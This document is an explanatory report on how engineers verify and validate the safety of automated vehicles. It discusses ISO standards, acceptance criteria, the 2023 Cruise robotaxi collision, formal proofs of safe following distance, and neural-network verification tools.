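# Choosing safety assessment methods for autonomous systems: verification and validation

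## What is the difference between verifying and validating a system's safety?

Before people depend on a system, engineers verify it by checking whether the system, or a part of it, meets its stated requirements. They validate it by checking whether those requirements, and the system built to meet them, give acceptable safety in the intended use. Whether an assessment method is suitable depends on the claim it must support, and a claim that a system meets its requirements needs different evidence from a claim that it is safe in use.

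The distinction applies to any engineered product, but it is harder to keep in mind for autonomous systems, which must act in surroundings that nobody can fully list beforehand. Most of the evidence comes from automated driving. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without continuous human supervision. Connected Automated Driving, a European information site, reserves the term for levels 3, 4 and 5 on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation. At level 3 a person must still be ready to take over, while at levels 4 and 5 the system must work without human backup.

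### The definitions

The software engineer Barry Boehm gave the best-known version of the distinction in 1984. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats his wording, in which validation means asking "am I building the right product?" and verification means asking "am I building the product right?"

ISO 26262, the main international standard on failures of car electronics, defines both terms more formally. FAME's *Verification* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy, defines verification as an evaluation that proves a system meets all its specifications at a particular stage of development. The entry takes this wording from a British vocabulary and traces it to the ISO standard. FAME's *Safety validation* (2024) defines safety validation as assurance, based on examination and tests, that the safety goals are adequate and that the system achieves them with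 sufficient integrity. A safety goal is a top-level requirement on the whole vehicle, such as avoiding unintended hard braking.

That second definition includes two checks. Checking whether the goals are adequate is validation in Boehm's "right product" sense, while checking whether the vehicle achieves them is closer to verification, carried out on the finished car. Day-to-day practice can focus more on the second check. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) describes a validation plan that contains test procedures for each safety goal, with a pass/fail criterion. A pass shows that the car meets the goal but gives no evidence that the goal is adequate.

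The two terms differ even less in general engineering standards. *VALU3S Vocabulary* (Smrčka, 2022) collects definitions from several ISO and IEEE standards. In one widely shared pair, verification confirms with objective evidence that a system fulfils specified requirements, and validation differs only in that the requirements are those for a specific intended use.

### Detecting a pedestrian

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first level 3 system. It gives the example of an ADS that must detect a pedestrian within 50 m, with an error of at most 1 m along the direction of travel.

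To verify that the sensors and software meet this requirement, engineers place pedestrians in front of the sensors, measure each one's position with a more accurate method, and compare it with the system's estimate.

Validation checks whether a car that meets the requirement injures few enough people, since the requirement exists to keep the car from hitting them. Measuring distances cannot establish this, partly because the outcome depends on speed. Assume that the car reacts half a second after detection and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. From 60 km/h it stops in about 31 m, so a detection at 50 m leaves room to spare. From 100 km/h it needs about 78 m, so a detection at 50 m comes too late to stop, even though the system can meet the same requirement at both speeds. The number of injuries also depends on how often people step in front of the car, whether the planning software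 brakes when it should, and how hard the car hits anyone it fails to avoid.

Werling and colleagues write that current perception systems cannot meet this requirement with certainty, and that intensive testing will always turn up cases that violate it. Verification therefore cannot confirm that a system always meets the requirement, but the tests do give a rate of misses. The requirement does not specify an acceptable rate, so that limit has to come from a judgement about tolerable harm.

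### Stating how much risk is acceptable

Much of the vocabulary for that judgement comes from ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a companion to ISO 26262. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems (ISO, 2018) and assumes that the intended behaviour is safe. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) mentions a camera blinded by direct sunlight. Another example is a gap in the specification, such as an unusual road sign that the designers left out.

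A claim that a system is safe in use must specify the conditions it covers. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and traffic, in which a system is designed to work. Werling and colleagues work through the example of a traffic-jam system for German motorways that drives at up to 60 km/h, by day or night, but does not operate in rain or at construction sites. Evidence that such a system is safe is only weak evidence that the same car would be safe on a wet country road.

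Residual risk is the risk that remains within the ODD after developers have put their safety measures in place. An acceptance criterion sets how much of this risk is tolerable, without reference to any test method. One of ISO's examples is a rate of one accident per given number of kilometres, which developers derive from traffic statistics, though ISO also allows qualitative criteria. Werling and colleagues use a "positive risk balance", which requires the system to cause injuries at a lower rate than human drivers do. They illustrate it with invented statistics of 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of manual driving. The human benchmark is therefore 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour, or one in about 6.7 million hours. They also multiply the system's rate by a safety factor greater than one before comparing it with the benchmark.

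A validation target is the pass mark for one test method, which developers derive from the acceptance criterion. ISO's example is an endurance run of a set number of hours with no hazardous behaviour. Reaching the target supports the claim that the system meets the criterion only to the extent that the run was long enough and resembled real use. ISO notes that a single criterion can require several targets.

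A safety case brings all this together in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) lists the kinds of evidence it can include: test results, analyses, expert opinion, and the output of model checking, which is an automated search through the possible states of a mathematical model. A safety case for the pedestrian example would need the measurements behind the 50 m figure. It would also need an argument linking that figure to an injury rate, because the measurements do not establish that link.

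### Known and unknown scenarios

A scenario is a described sequence of traffic events in which assessors judge how the system behaves. ISO 21448 has separate clauses for hazardous scenarios that developers have identified in advance and those they have not. The clause on known scenarios covers verification of the sensors, planning algorithms, actuators and integrated system, and then the residual risk. The clause on unknown scenarios covers the residual risk and the validation results that bear on it, and has no verification headings.

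Verification cannot cover situations that nobody has thought of, because nobody can write requirements for them. Developers have to rely on indirect evidence instead. They expose the system to conditions like those of real use for long enough, count the surprises, and estimate how much danger they have not yet encountered.

Suppose the team behind the pedestrian detector tested it on people who were standing, walking and running. Someone crouching behind an open umbrella is then an unknown scenario until a test car encounters one and fails to detect them. The team can then write a requirement for that scenario and test against it. "Unknown" therefore means unknown to the developers, and scenarios become known as they learn more. The hazard itself may already be familiar. Any developer has "the car fails to brake for a pedestrian" on their list of hazards, but they haven't identified the unknown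 circumstances that would cause it.

Nobody can say with confidence how large the unknown part is. Werling and colleagues know of no method that is certain to identify every hazard, even for a product as restricted as a motorway traffic-jam system. They combine systematic methods with field data to reduce the chance of missing a hazard.

### Risk in one scenario and average risk

Even if every scenario is known, "safe" could refer to either the risk to people in a particular scenario or the average risk across all use. The average also depends on how often each scenario occurs.

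For scenarios that occur as brief events, Werling and colleagues compute the injury rate from a single scenario as a product of four terms:

injuries per hour = (occurrences of the scenario per hour) × (probability that the system behaves hazardously) × (probability that a collision follows) × (probability that the collision injures someone)

Adding up the scenarios gives the total to compare with the acceptance criterion. The figures below are invented to show how the two quantities can differ.

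| | Pedestrian in daylight | Pedestrian on an unlit road |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per hour of driving | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Probability that the system fails to react | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Probability of a collision after that failure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that the collision causes severe or fatal injury | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Severe or fatal injuries per encounter | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
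| Severe or fatal injuries per hour of driving | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is below the illustrative human benchmark of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The system is therefore safer than human drivers on average, but it would fail if the criterion included a safety factor of two. A person on the unlit road faces ten thousand times the risk per encounter that a person in daylight does. A criterion based on average risk permits this, so an assessor who finds it unacceptable needs a separate criterion for the unlit road.

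The encounter rates in the first row are a small exposure model, a statistical description of how often each situation occurs in real use. Tests of individual scenarios can supply the second row but not the first. If the operator moves the cars to a district where encounters on unlit roads are five times as common, the total rises to 5.1 × 10⁻⁷, more than three times the old benchmark. The human benchmark for that district might also be higher and would need to be recalculated. The validation has to start again, even though the car has not changed and every verification result still holds.

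Assessors also choose which collisions to include in the total. Werling and colleagues leave out collisions that other road users cause by misconduct and that the system cannot prevent. Two assessors who both claim a lower injury rate than human drivers may therefore have counted different crashes.

### The same words for different claims

So far this report has used each word with a single meaning, but the literature does not, and engineers have noticed. Armstrong (2011) gave a talk titled *Validation: Losing its Differentiation* at the symposium of INCOSE, the systems engineering society.

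The word "validation" causes confusion partly because engineers apply it to different things. A diagram from INCOSE separates validation of the requirements, the design and the finished system. In aviation, validation mainly means checking that the requirements are correct and complete, which engineers can do before the product exists. Under ISO 26262, safety validation comes late and concerns the integrated vehicle, so an aircraft engineer could finish validation at a stage when a car engineer could not yet start it. *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) compares ISO 26262 with DO-254, the standard for electronic hardware in aircraft, and finds that the two standards give different meanings to both "verification" and "validation".

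Machine learning uses "validation" in a third sense, unrelated to the other two. A validation set is data that developers hold back from training and use to compare models or adjust their settings. If a pedestrian detector finds 99% of the people in its validation set, developers know how well it performs on similar data, but not how many people the car will hit.

In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) begin with the textbook distinction, in which validation concerns a system's purpose in its operational environment. They then define "safety validation" as investigating whether a system adheres to a safety property in its operational domain, for example that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. Searching for violations of a given property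 is verification in Boehm's sense, because the search assumes the property is correct. Corso and colleagues say that many of the algorithms they survey serve both purposes, and that they prefer "validation" because it emphasizes full-scale prototypes in simulated operating conditions.

The distinction is no clearer within automated driving. FAME's *Validation* (2025), which again draws on the British vocabulary, includes proof that a product meets its "stated performance requirements", which most engineers would call verification. The approval procedure that Ploeg and colleagues designed for Singapore has a step called "physical safety validation", which is meant to verify the vehicle's performance against pass/fail thresholds. Its "scenario verification" step selects which scenarios are worth testing for a given vehicle, which is closer to checking whether the test is the right one.

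In BMW's framework, Werling and colleagues use "validation" to mean checking the safety concept (the system's architecture and the requirements on its parts) against top-level safety requirements. Taken alone, this only checks one set of requirements against another. But they release the system only if the total risk across all the hazard scenarios they have identified meets the acceptance criterion. Their validation therefore supports a claim about safety in use, to the extent that the list of scenarios and the exposure data are sound.

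You can't tell from the fact that a system was tested whether it was verified or validated. ISO 26262's definition of testing, as given in FAME's *Testing* (2024), covers both verifying that an item satisfies its requirements and validating that the requirements suit their context.

An assessor should therefore write down the specific claim instead of just calling the system "validated". "Validated for pedestrian detection" could mean that a detector did well on held-out images, that a search in simulation found no collision, or that a car met the 50 m figure on a test track. It could also mean that the car severely injures fewer people per hour than human drivers do on the roads and in the weather of its ODD, at a stated level of confidence. Only the last claim is about safety in use, and the evidence for the other three does not establish it.

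## Why can a system pass verification and still be unsafe?

Verification checks a system against its written requirements, so it cannot reveal mistakes in those requirements. A system can pass and still hurt people because nobody wrote the requirement that would have protected them, or because a requirement rests on an assumption that does not hold where the system operates. It can also pass because the tests missed the rare cases in which it breaks a requirement.

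### Missing requirements

Werling and colleagues use potholes to explain how engineers can miss a safety requirement. Under ISO 26262, engineers begin with an "item definition", which describes what the product should do. They then ask how the electronics could fail to do it, which of those failures would be dangerous, and how to prevent or contain them. Suppose the item definition for an automated car does not mention bad road surfaces. A car that hits a deep pothole at full speed is not malfunctioning in the standard's sense, because it has not departed from its specification. The engineers therefore find no hazard to analyse, derive no safety requirement and build no mechanism to slow the car down. The car still passes every later test because none of them involves potholes.

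ISO 26262 assumes that the specification it starts from is safe. According to Werling and colleagues, this is because the standard's developers did not consider safety at that level. The omission does less harm when a person is driving. In the BMW paper's example of a lane-keeping assistant, a driver cannot control a violent steering movement even with both hands on the wheel, so engineers limit the steering force. They can specify and verify that limit without complex perception. The driver will probably correct a gentle drift out of the lane, so the team might accept one such failure every 1,000 hours. Once nobody is driving, the specification has to cover everything the driver used to deal with, including potholes.

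Some missing requirements concern other road users. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, describe a car that drives dangerously even though its sensors and software all work. It may brake so hard for a vehicle cutting in that the car behind hits it, or it may linger in another driver's blind spot. They argue that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 addresses such interactions. This claim seems too strong for ISO 21448, which covers specification gaps and poor decisions as well as weak sensors. A missing rule about braking when another car is close behind is a specification gap, although developers still have to notice it.

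### Why "drive safely" is hard to write down

Developers cannot solve the problem just by writing longer specifications. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) calls the difficulty a "semantic gap" between what people intend the system to do, which is partly implicit and often ambiguous, and the explicit specification from which engineers build it.

Burton and colleagues trace the gap to three causes. The surroundings are too complex and changeable to describe in full. The system is also complex, and its limited understanding of a scene makes its behaviour hard to predict. And developers are handing the system judgements that people used to make, including ethical and legal ones. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024), a later article from York, gives the example of driving from York to London. A human driver decides the details on the way, such as how much room to give a wobbling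 cyclist or whether to cross a solid line to get past a broken-down van. A machine can do this only if its developers have found a way to build those decisions in.

Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning does not solve this problem. Developers can train a system on examples instead of writing rules, but they must still show that the learned behaviour matches what people intended, and they have no complete statement of that intention to compare it with.

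### Requirements that are wrong for the environment

A system can meet a precise requirement that is wrong for the place where it operates. Suppose a car must detect any cyclist within 30 m before it pulls out across a cycle lane, and it needs 4 seconds to clear the lane. A cyclist at 20 km/h takes 5.4 seconds to cover 30 m, so the requirement leaves a margin. A fast electric bike at 45 km/h takes 2.4 seconds. If such bikes become common, the car will still pass the original test, but it will pull out in front of riders its sensors were never required to detect.

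Burton and colleagues expect changes like this in cities as new kinds of transport appear and people adapt their behaviour to automated vehicles. Developers can narrow the gap by restricting the ODD, for instance to certain stretches of motorway in limited weather, or to city districts for which they have detailed maps. This makes the product less useful, and it helps only while the assumptions behind the restriction hold, so somebody has to keep checking them after release.

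### Requirements that cannot be met with certainty

Perception systems cannot meet BMW's 50 m pedestrian requirement every time. Burton and colleagues illustrate why with a neural network that analyses video. In one frame, it might give a probability of 83% that a region contains a pedestrian. In the next, which looks the same to a human, it might give 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign.

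According to Werling and colleagues, ISO 26262 handles perception errors badly because it expects engineers to resolve every error they identify. Engineers can do this for ordinary programming bugs but not for every perception error, and the standard allows for such uncertainty only in random hardware failures.

Engineers can instead require a detection rate, such as 9,999 out of 10,000 pedestrians, but they then have to justify that rate. ISO 21448 suggests deriving such figures from the acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle, but Werling and colleagues criticize it as vague about how to do this. Without a derivation, a team could simply choose the rate its detector already achieves, and passing the test would provide little evidence of safety. Even with a justified rate, a finite test can only estimate the system's actual rate, and measuring rare misses takes a great deal of data.

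### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

These failures can be hard to tell apart in a real accident. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and filed a redacted copy of the analysis with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent reconstructed the following sequence (speeds and distances converted to metric).

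| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h; the Cruise car is travelling at 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 m before the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise system sends commands to brake and steer |
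| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The Cruise car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 12 km/h |
| 8.8 | It stops again, about 6 m further on |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a collision detection subsystem that chose what the car did after a crash. In many cases the car was supposed to pull over out of traffic, and in others to stay where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Cruise wrote that staying put was the desired response in this kind of collision, so the car failed to do what its designers wanted, which is a matter for verification. Engineers could test for this failure by driving a car into a dummy lying low on the road and checking whether the car stays still afterward.

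Exponent traced the error to the subsystem's estimate of where the impact occurred, which it based on the tracked positions of nearby objects just before contact. By then, the lidars (laser range sensors) it relied on had almost no view of the pedestrian apart from one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The subsystem therefore registered a side impact instead of a frontal one, and selected a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because a lane edge was mislabelled in its map, the system did not accept its position as a suitable place to stop.

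Even if the collision had been a side impact, as the subsystem concluded, Cruise's design would have allowed the car to move off after hitting what it had to presume was a person. The collision logic treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a vulnerable road user. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, criticizes this design choice in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He argues that after a collision, a car should wait for remote staff and not move until the position of everyone nearby is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. The Cruise car waited about a twentieth of a second and was already pulling over by the time remote staff connected.

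The manoeuvre was meant to achieve a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the industry uses this term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if another option would reduce it further. With a person under the car, staying in the lane was clearly safer than leaving it. Tests of whether the car pulled over correctly would not have exposed the problem, because the car should not have pulled over.

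The system was also designed to check whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would cross the Cruise car's own path, but not whether they would hit each other, even though the paths it predicted for them before the impact were consistent with a collision. Exponent lists the failure to anticipate that she might re-enter the lane as a contributing factor. Koopman adds that the car sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was crossing in front of it, because its model predicted that she would be gone in time. He considers this inconsistent with California's crosswalk rule. As he quotes it, the rule requires drivers to slow down "or take any other action" needed to protect the pedestrian, so a breach is arguable.

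Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the Cruise accident, but NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the recall as one for a defect in the driving software. The two descriptions are compatible if they use different standards of correctness. The software failed to produce the outcome Cruise wanted, but it may have followed its instructions exactly by locating the impact from the latest tracking data. In that case, the instructions were inadequate. Koopman interprets the finding this way and calls the problem one of "functional insufficiencies", the term ISO 21448 uses.

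More thorough tests against the instructions for Cruise's code should have caught the error if the code departed from them, but those tests would have passed if the instructions themselves were inadequate. Outsiders cannot tell which happened because Cruise released the collision logic only in heavily redacted form.

Koopman and Exponent also disagree about the first impact. Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have avoided it even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. A human driver would probably have failed too, since drivers typically need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and would then have needed more than a second to brake. But Exponent also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented contact, and the Nissan had hit the pedestrian two seconds before that. An automated system that reacted to the Nissan's collision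 could therefore probably have stopped in time.

Koopman uses the same calculation to argue that the car could have avoided her. Braking at 0.78 seconds would have required instant recognition, because she had only just landed in the lane. The better argument is that the car should have slowed as soon as it detected a person being hit a few feet away. Checking the existing software against its specification cannot show whether the specification should require this.

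There is less disagreement about what followed. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. This admission is more persuasive because Cruise commissioned the published material while trying to regain the trust of regulators and the public, and Koopman advises readers to assume that it presents the facts as favourably to Cruise as possible. Cruise said that its software update would have kept the car stationary in this collision, but described the update only as a change to the collision detection subsystem. It is therefore unclear whether a car with the update could still move off by itself after hitting someone with its side.

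### Two philosophical objections

There are two well-known arguments that neither verification nor validation can make a system's safety certain, however carefully both are done.

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer pointed out that a mathematical proof about a program concerns an abstract model. The proof can show that an algorithm gives the right result on a machine that behaves as described in the axioms, but whether a physical machine behaves that way is an empirical question that no proof can settle. Cruise's map, for example, had a mislabelled lane edge. Engineers could have proved that the car never moves off when its map places it in the outermost lane. The proof would have been correct, but the car would still have moved because the map did not match the street.

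Supporters of formal proof can accept this and still defend its use. A proof rules out errors of reasoning within the model and makes the assumptions explicit, so engineers know what they have to check by observation. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report a similar view from a 2024 seminar of researchers and industrial engineers. The participants said that proofs of correctness depend on context, and that how to describe that context is an open problem. They also noted that somebody has to validate the formal model itself. Proofs are therefore still useful if Fetzer's argument is right, but a safety case cannot rest on a proof alone.

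In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz made the corresponding argument about validation, using models of natural systems such as groundwater. These systems are open, so modellers never know all the relevant inputs and must fill the gaps with assumptions. If a model's predictions match the observations, the model may be right, but a different model might have matched them equally well, or two errors might have cancelled out.

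Road traffic is open in the same sense. A simulation might have pedestrians step into the road half as often as they really do, and have the car hit them twice as often as the real one would. The two errors would cancel, so the total number of collisions would be right. But the simulation would give the wrong answer about a software update that changes how the car reacts, and nobody could detect this from the total.

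The usual reply is that validation provides graded, revisable support for a model, not proof that it is true. Oreskes and her co-authors accepted that agreement with observations can partly confirm a model, and that more numerous and more varied observations confirm it better. On this view, calling a driving system validated means that current evidence supports its use in stated conditions to a stated degree. This is a good reply, but assessors who rely on it must give some idea of how strong the support is, and they will struggle to do that for conditions unlike any they have tested.

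### Good results without a working safety mechanism

Conversely, a good record in use does not show that every part of a system works. By Cruise's count, the October collision was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles of driving. The collision detection subsystem had been part of Cruise's driverless software since October 2021. After the accident, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with this subsystem every 10 million to 100 million miles.

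If that estimate is right, a fleet would have had a 61% to 95% chance of driving five million miles without such an event. A clean record was therefore likely even with the flaw present. Most of those miles did not test the mechanism, because it acts only after a crash. Engineers have to stage or simulate a crash to find out whether it works. After the accident, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and simulating comparable collisions.

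## What can proofs and requirement tests establish?

The most familiar way to verify a system is requirement-based testing, such as staging a crash to check whether the car stays still afterwards. Engineers can also cause faults on purpose, search a mathematical model for unsafe states, or prove that the model has none. The result of each method depends on its assumptions, such as a list of faults or a limit on how hard other cars brake.

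### Testing requirements and injecting faults

In requirement-based testing, engineers turn each requirement into test cases. A test case specifies the starting conditions, what happens to the system, and what counts as a pass. Suppose a car must start braking within 0.5 seconds after the car in front does. Engineers might test this at several speeds, with different loads, on wet and dry roads. A pass shows that the car met the requirement in those runs.

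To extend the result to conditions between the runs, engineers must assume that the system behaves similarly there. That assumption is often reasonable for brakes, because stopping distance changes smoothly with speed. It is less reasonable for neural networks, whose output can change sharply between two frames that look the same to a person, as in Burton and colleagues' example.

Testing every combination of scenario variables soon becomes impractical. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) counts the tests needed by dividing the range of possible scenarios into small cells and requiring a safe result in each. If engineers divide each of six variables, such as the speeds of two cars and the gap between them, into 20 intervals, there are 64 million cells. Running a one-minute test for each cell, one after another, would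 take about 122 years. Even then, each test would have to represent every case in its cell.

Fault injection tests a system's mechanisms for handling faults. Real faults are too rare to wait for, so engineers cause them deliberately. They cut the power to a radar, corrupt a value in memory or delay a message, then check whether the system detects the fault and reaches a safe state in time.

Fault injection takes a list of faults as given. If a system copes with 990 of 1,000 injected faults, engineers can infer that it would cope with about 99% of real faults only if the injected ones are a fair sample of real ones. The method also provides little evidence about hazards that arise when every part works. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the Cruise collision, so injecting such faults would probably not have exposed its cause.

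### Searching a model for unsafe states

Formal methods use mathematical logic to show that a system has a precisely stated property. This may be impossible for a complex system, so engineers often verify a simplified model of it instead (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024, *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*).

Stating the property precisely can change its meaning. Zhao and colleagues start with the rule "never cause a collision in traffic". Their logical language doesn't define "cause", so they replace it with "be in". They also add a time limit to keep the calculation manageable. The car must now avoid being in any collision for, say, the next 25 seconds. This is stricter than the original rule because it includes collisions that other people cause, but weaker because it stops applying after 25 seconds.

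Model checking, the automated search through a model's possible states, suits software that switches between a limited number of modes. Suppose a level 3 system must begin a controlled stop if the driver ignores a request to take over for ten seconds. The checker tries every order in which the driver, the sensors and the timers could act. It either confirms that the model always begins the stop or gives engineers a sequence of events in which it does not.

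However, the number of states grows quickly. Twenty on/off signals have about a million combinations, and forty have about a trillion. Positions and speeds are even harder to check because they vary continuously. Zhao and colleagues write that traditional model checking does not apply to continuous motion, and that dividing the motion into fine steps takes too much computing.

Reachability analysis handles continuous motion by computing every state a system could enter. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s² will be between 16 and 21 m further along the road after one second, whatever the driver or software does. A tool can compute the same kind of range for a cyclist. If the two ranges do not overlap, a collision at that moment is impossible within the model. The tool repeats the calculation over short intervals to cover a whole manoeuvre.

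Exact ranges are often hard to compute, so many tools use slightly larger ones that are certain to contain them. A finding of no overlap is still reliable, but an overlap may be a false alarm. Knowing how the car's software chooses its actions narrows the ranges, though an outside assessor may not have access to that information. In 2022, Zhao and colleagues described the trade-off between realistic motion and computing time as a major limitation.

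### A proof about following distance

Engineers can also prove a property directly, without listing or computing states. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of mathematical driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The authors worked at Mobileye, a company that develops automated driving technology. One of the rules gives the distance a car must keep from the car in front so that it can always stop in time. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, sets out the formula and its proof:

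safe gap = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here *vᵣ* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during that time and then brakes at *b*. The front car brakes at no more than *B*. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the response time is 0.5 seconds. The rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during the response and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s².

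We only need to consider the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at the full 2 m/s² for the whole response time and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² throughout. This is because if the rear car accelerated less or the front car braked less, the gap between them would be at least as large at every later moment.

After half a second, the rear car has reached 21 m/s and the front car has slowed to 16 m/s. The rear car then brakes at half the front car's rate, so it is still moving faster when the front car stops at 2.5 seconds, and it doesn't stop until 5.75 seconds. The gap therefore shrinks until the rear car stops, so the proof only requires comparing the two stopping positions.

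During the response, the rear car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m. It then needs 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.125 m to stop, for a total of 65.375 m. The front car stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m. The cars do not collide if the gap at the start is more than 65.375 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m.

With other starting speeds, the front car may pull away before the rear car catches up. Hasuo shows that the gap is then smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, if the front car's maximum braking rate is higher than the rear car's. Checking those two moments is enough to rule out a collision at any time in between.

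Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the rule with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. They showed that every permitted decision leaves the rear car able to stop behind the point where the front car could stop. The result therefore applies to a drive with any number of decisions and to any speeds the model allows, which is more than any set of test runs could cover.

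### When the front car brakes harder

Now suppose that the front car can brake at 10 m/s².

| | Front car brakes at 8 m/s² | Front car brakes at 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's total stopping distance | 65.375 m | 65.375 m |
| Front car's stopping distance | 25 m | 20 m |
| Safe gap | 40.375 m | 45.375 m |

A rear car that kept a gap of 40.5 m would satisfy the original rule, but in the worst case it would hit the front car at about 22 km/h. The proof is correct because it applies only to front cars that brake at 8 m/s² or less. Rechecking the algebra or running the proof through another theorem prover would not reveal the problem.

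Developers can test some of the proof's assumptions as requirements on their own car. On a track, they can measure whether it responds within 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s². But the front car's braking rate depends on other people's vehicles, so developers need data on how hard vehicles brake in the ODD to find out whether 8 m/s² is a suitable limit. Checking that limit is therefore part of validation.

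Assuming a higher limit on the front car's deceleration would be safer, but the rear car would have to leave a longer gap, and other drivers might cut into it. Some events would exceed almost any limit. Hasuo excludes the case where a comet hits the front car and stops it instantly. A front car that runs into a stationary lorry might stop almost as suddenly, and the rear car would then need a gap of nearly 65.4 m.

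RSS also assumes that other road users behave responsibly, for instance by not cutting in recklessly. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because no rule can protect a car when all the vehicles around it close in. Hasuo argues that a car following the RSS principles is not responsible for an accident, but he does not expect the rules to eliminate accidents. To estimate how many people the car will injure, an assessor still needs to know how often others break the rules and how often the car in front brakes harder than the proof assumes.

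### Monitoring the assumptions on the road

A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates. Strauss and Mitsch derive monitors from their formal model using a method called ModelPlex. The monitor takes measurements at two moments and checks whether the model allows the change between them. If so, the safety proof applies to that step. If the front car slows at 10 m/s², for example, the change falls outside the model and the monitor can raise an alarm.

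In the example with a gap of 40.5 m, an alarm could come early enough to help. Even if the rear car accelerated for the whole response time, braking at about 4.4 m/s² instead of 4 would prevent the collision. But developers have to design that response and verify that it works. Leahy and colleagues, for example, describe a monitor that detects when a vehicle's brakes have weakened. Developers still have to choose whether the vehicle should brake earlier from then on, drive only in less hazardous conditions, or stop altogether.

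A monitor also depends on its measurements. If it uses the same object tracks as the driving software and the sensors miss a pedestrian, the monitor will miss the pedestrian too. Separate sensors would help, as long as they do not fail in the same conditions.

### What tools can prove about neural networks

The RSS proof covers a short formula, but much of an automated car's software consists of neural networks with far too many parameters to analyse by hand. Neural-network verification tools check whether a network's output meets a given condition for every input in a given set. Many compute upper and lower bounds on what each part of the network could produce. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. It ends with a proof, a counterexample (an input whose output violates the condition), or no answer within the time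 limit.

An annual competition tests these tools on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 13 tools on 30 sets of problems. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). These are some of the 2026 results for the winning tool, alpha-beta-CROWN.

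| What the network does | Inputs that each property covers | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft which way to turn (ACAS Xu) | Ranges of five measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifies photographs (VGG-16) | Changes to between one pixel and the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Detects objects (reduced YOLO) | Small changes to an image of 52 × 52 pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
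| Recognizes objects indoors | Tiny movements of the camera | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognizes traffic signs | Changes across the whole image | 0 | 36 | 9 |

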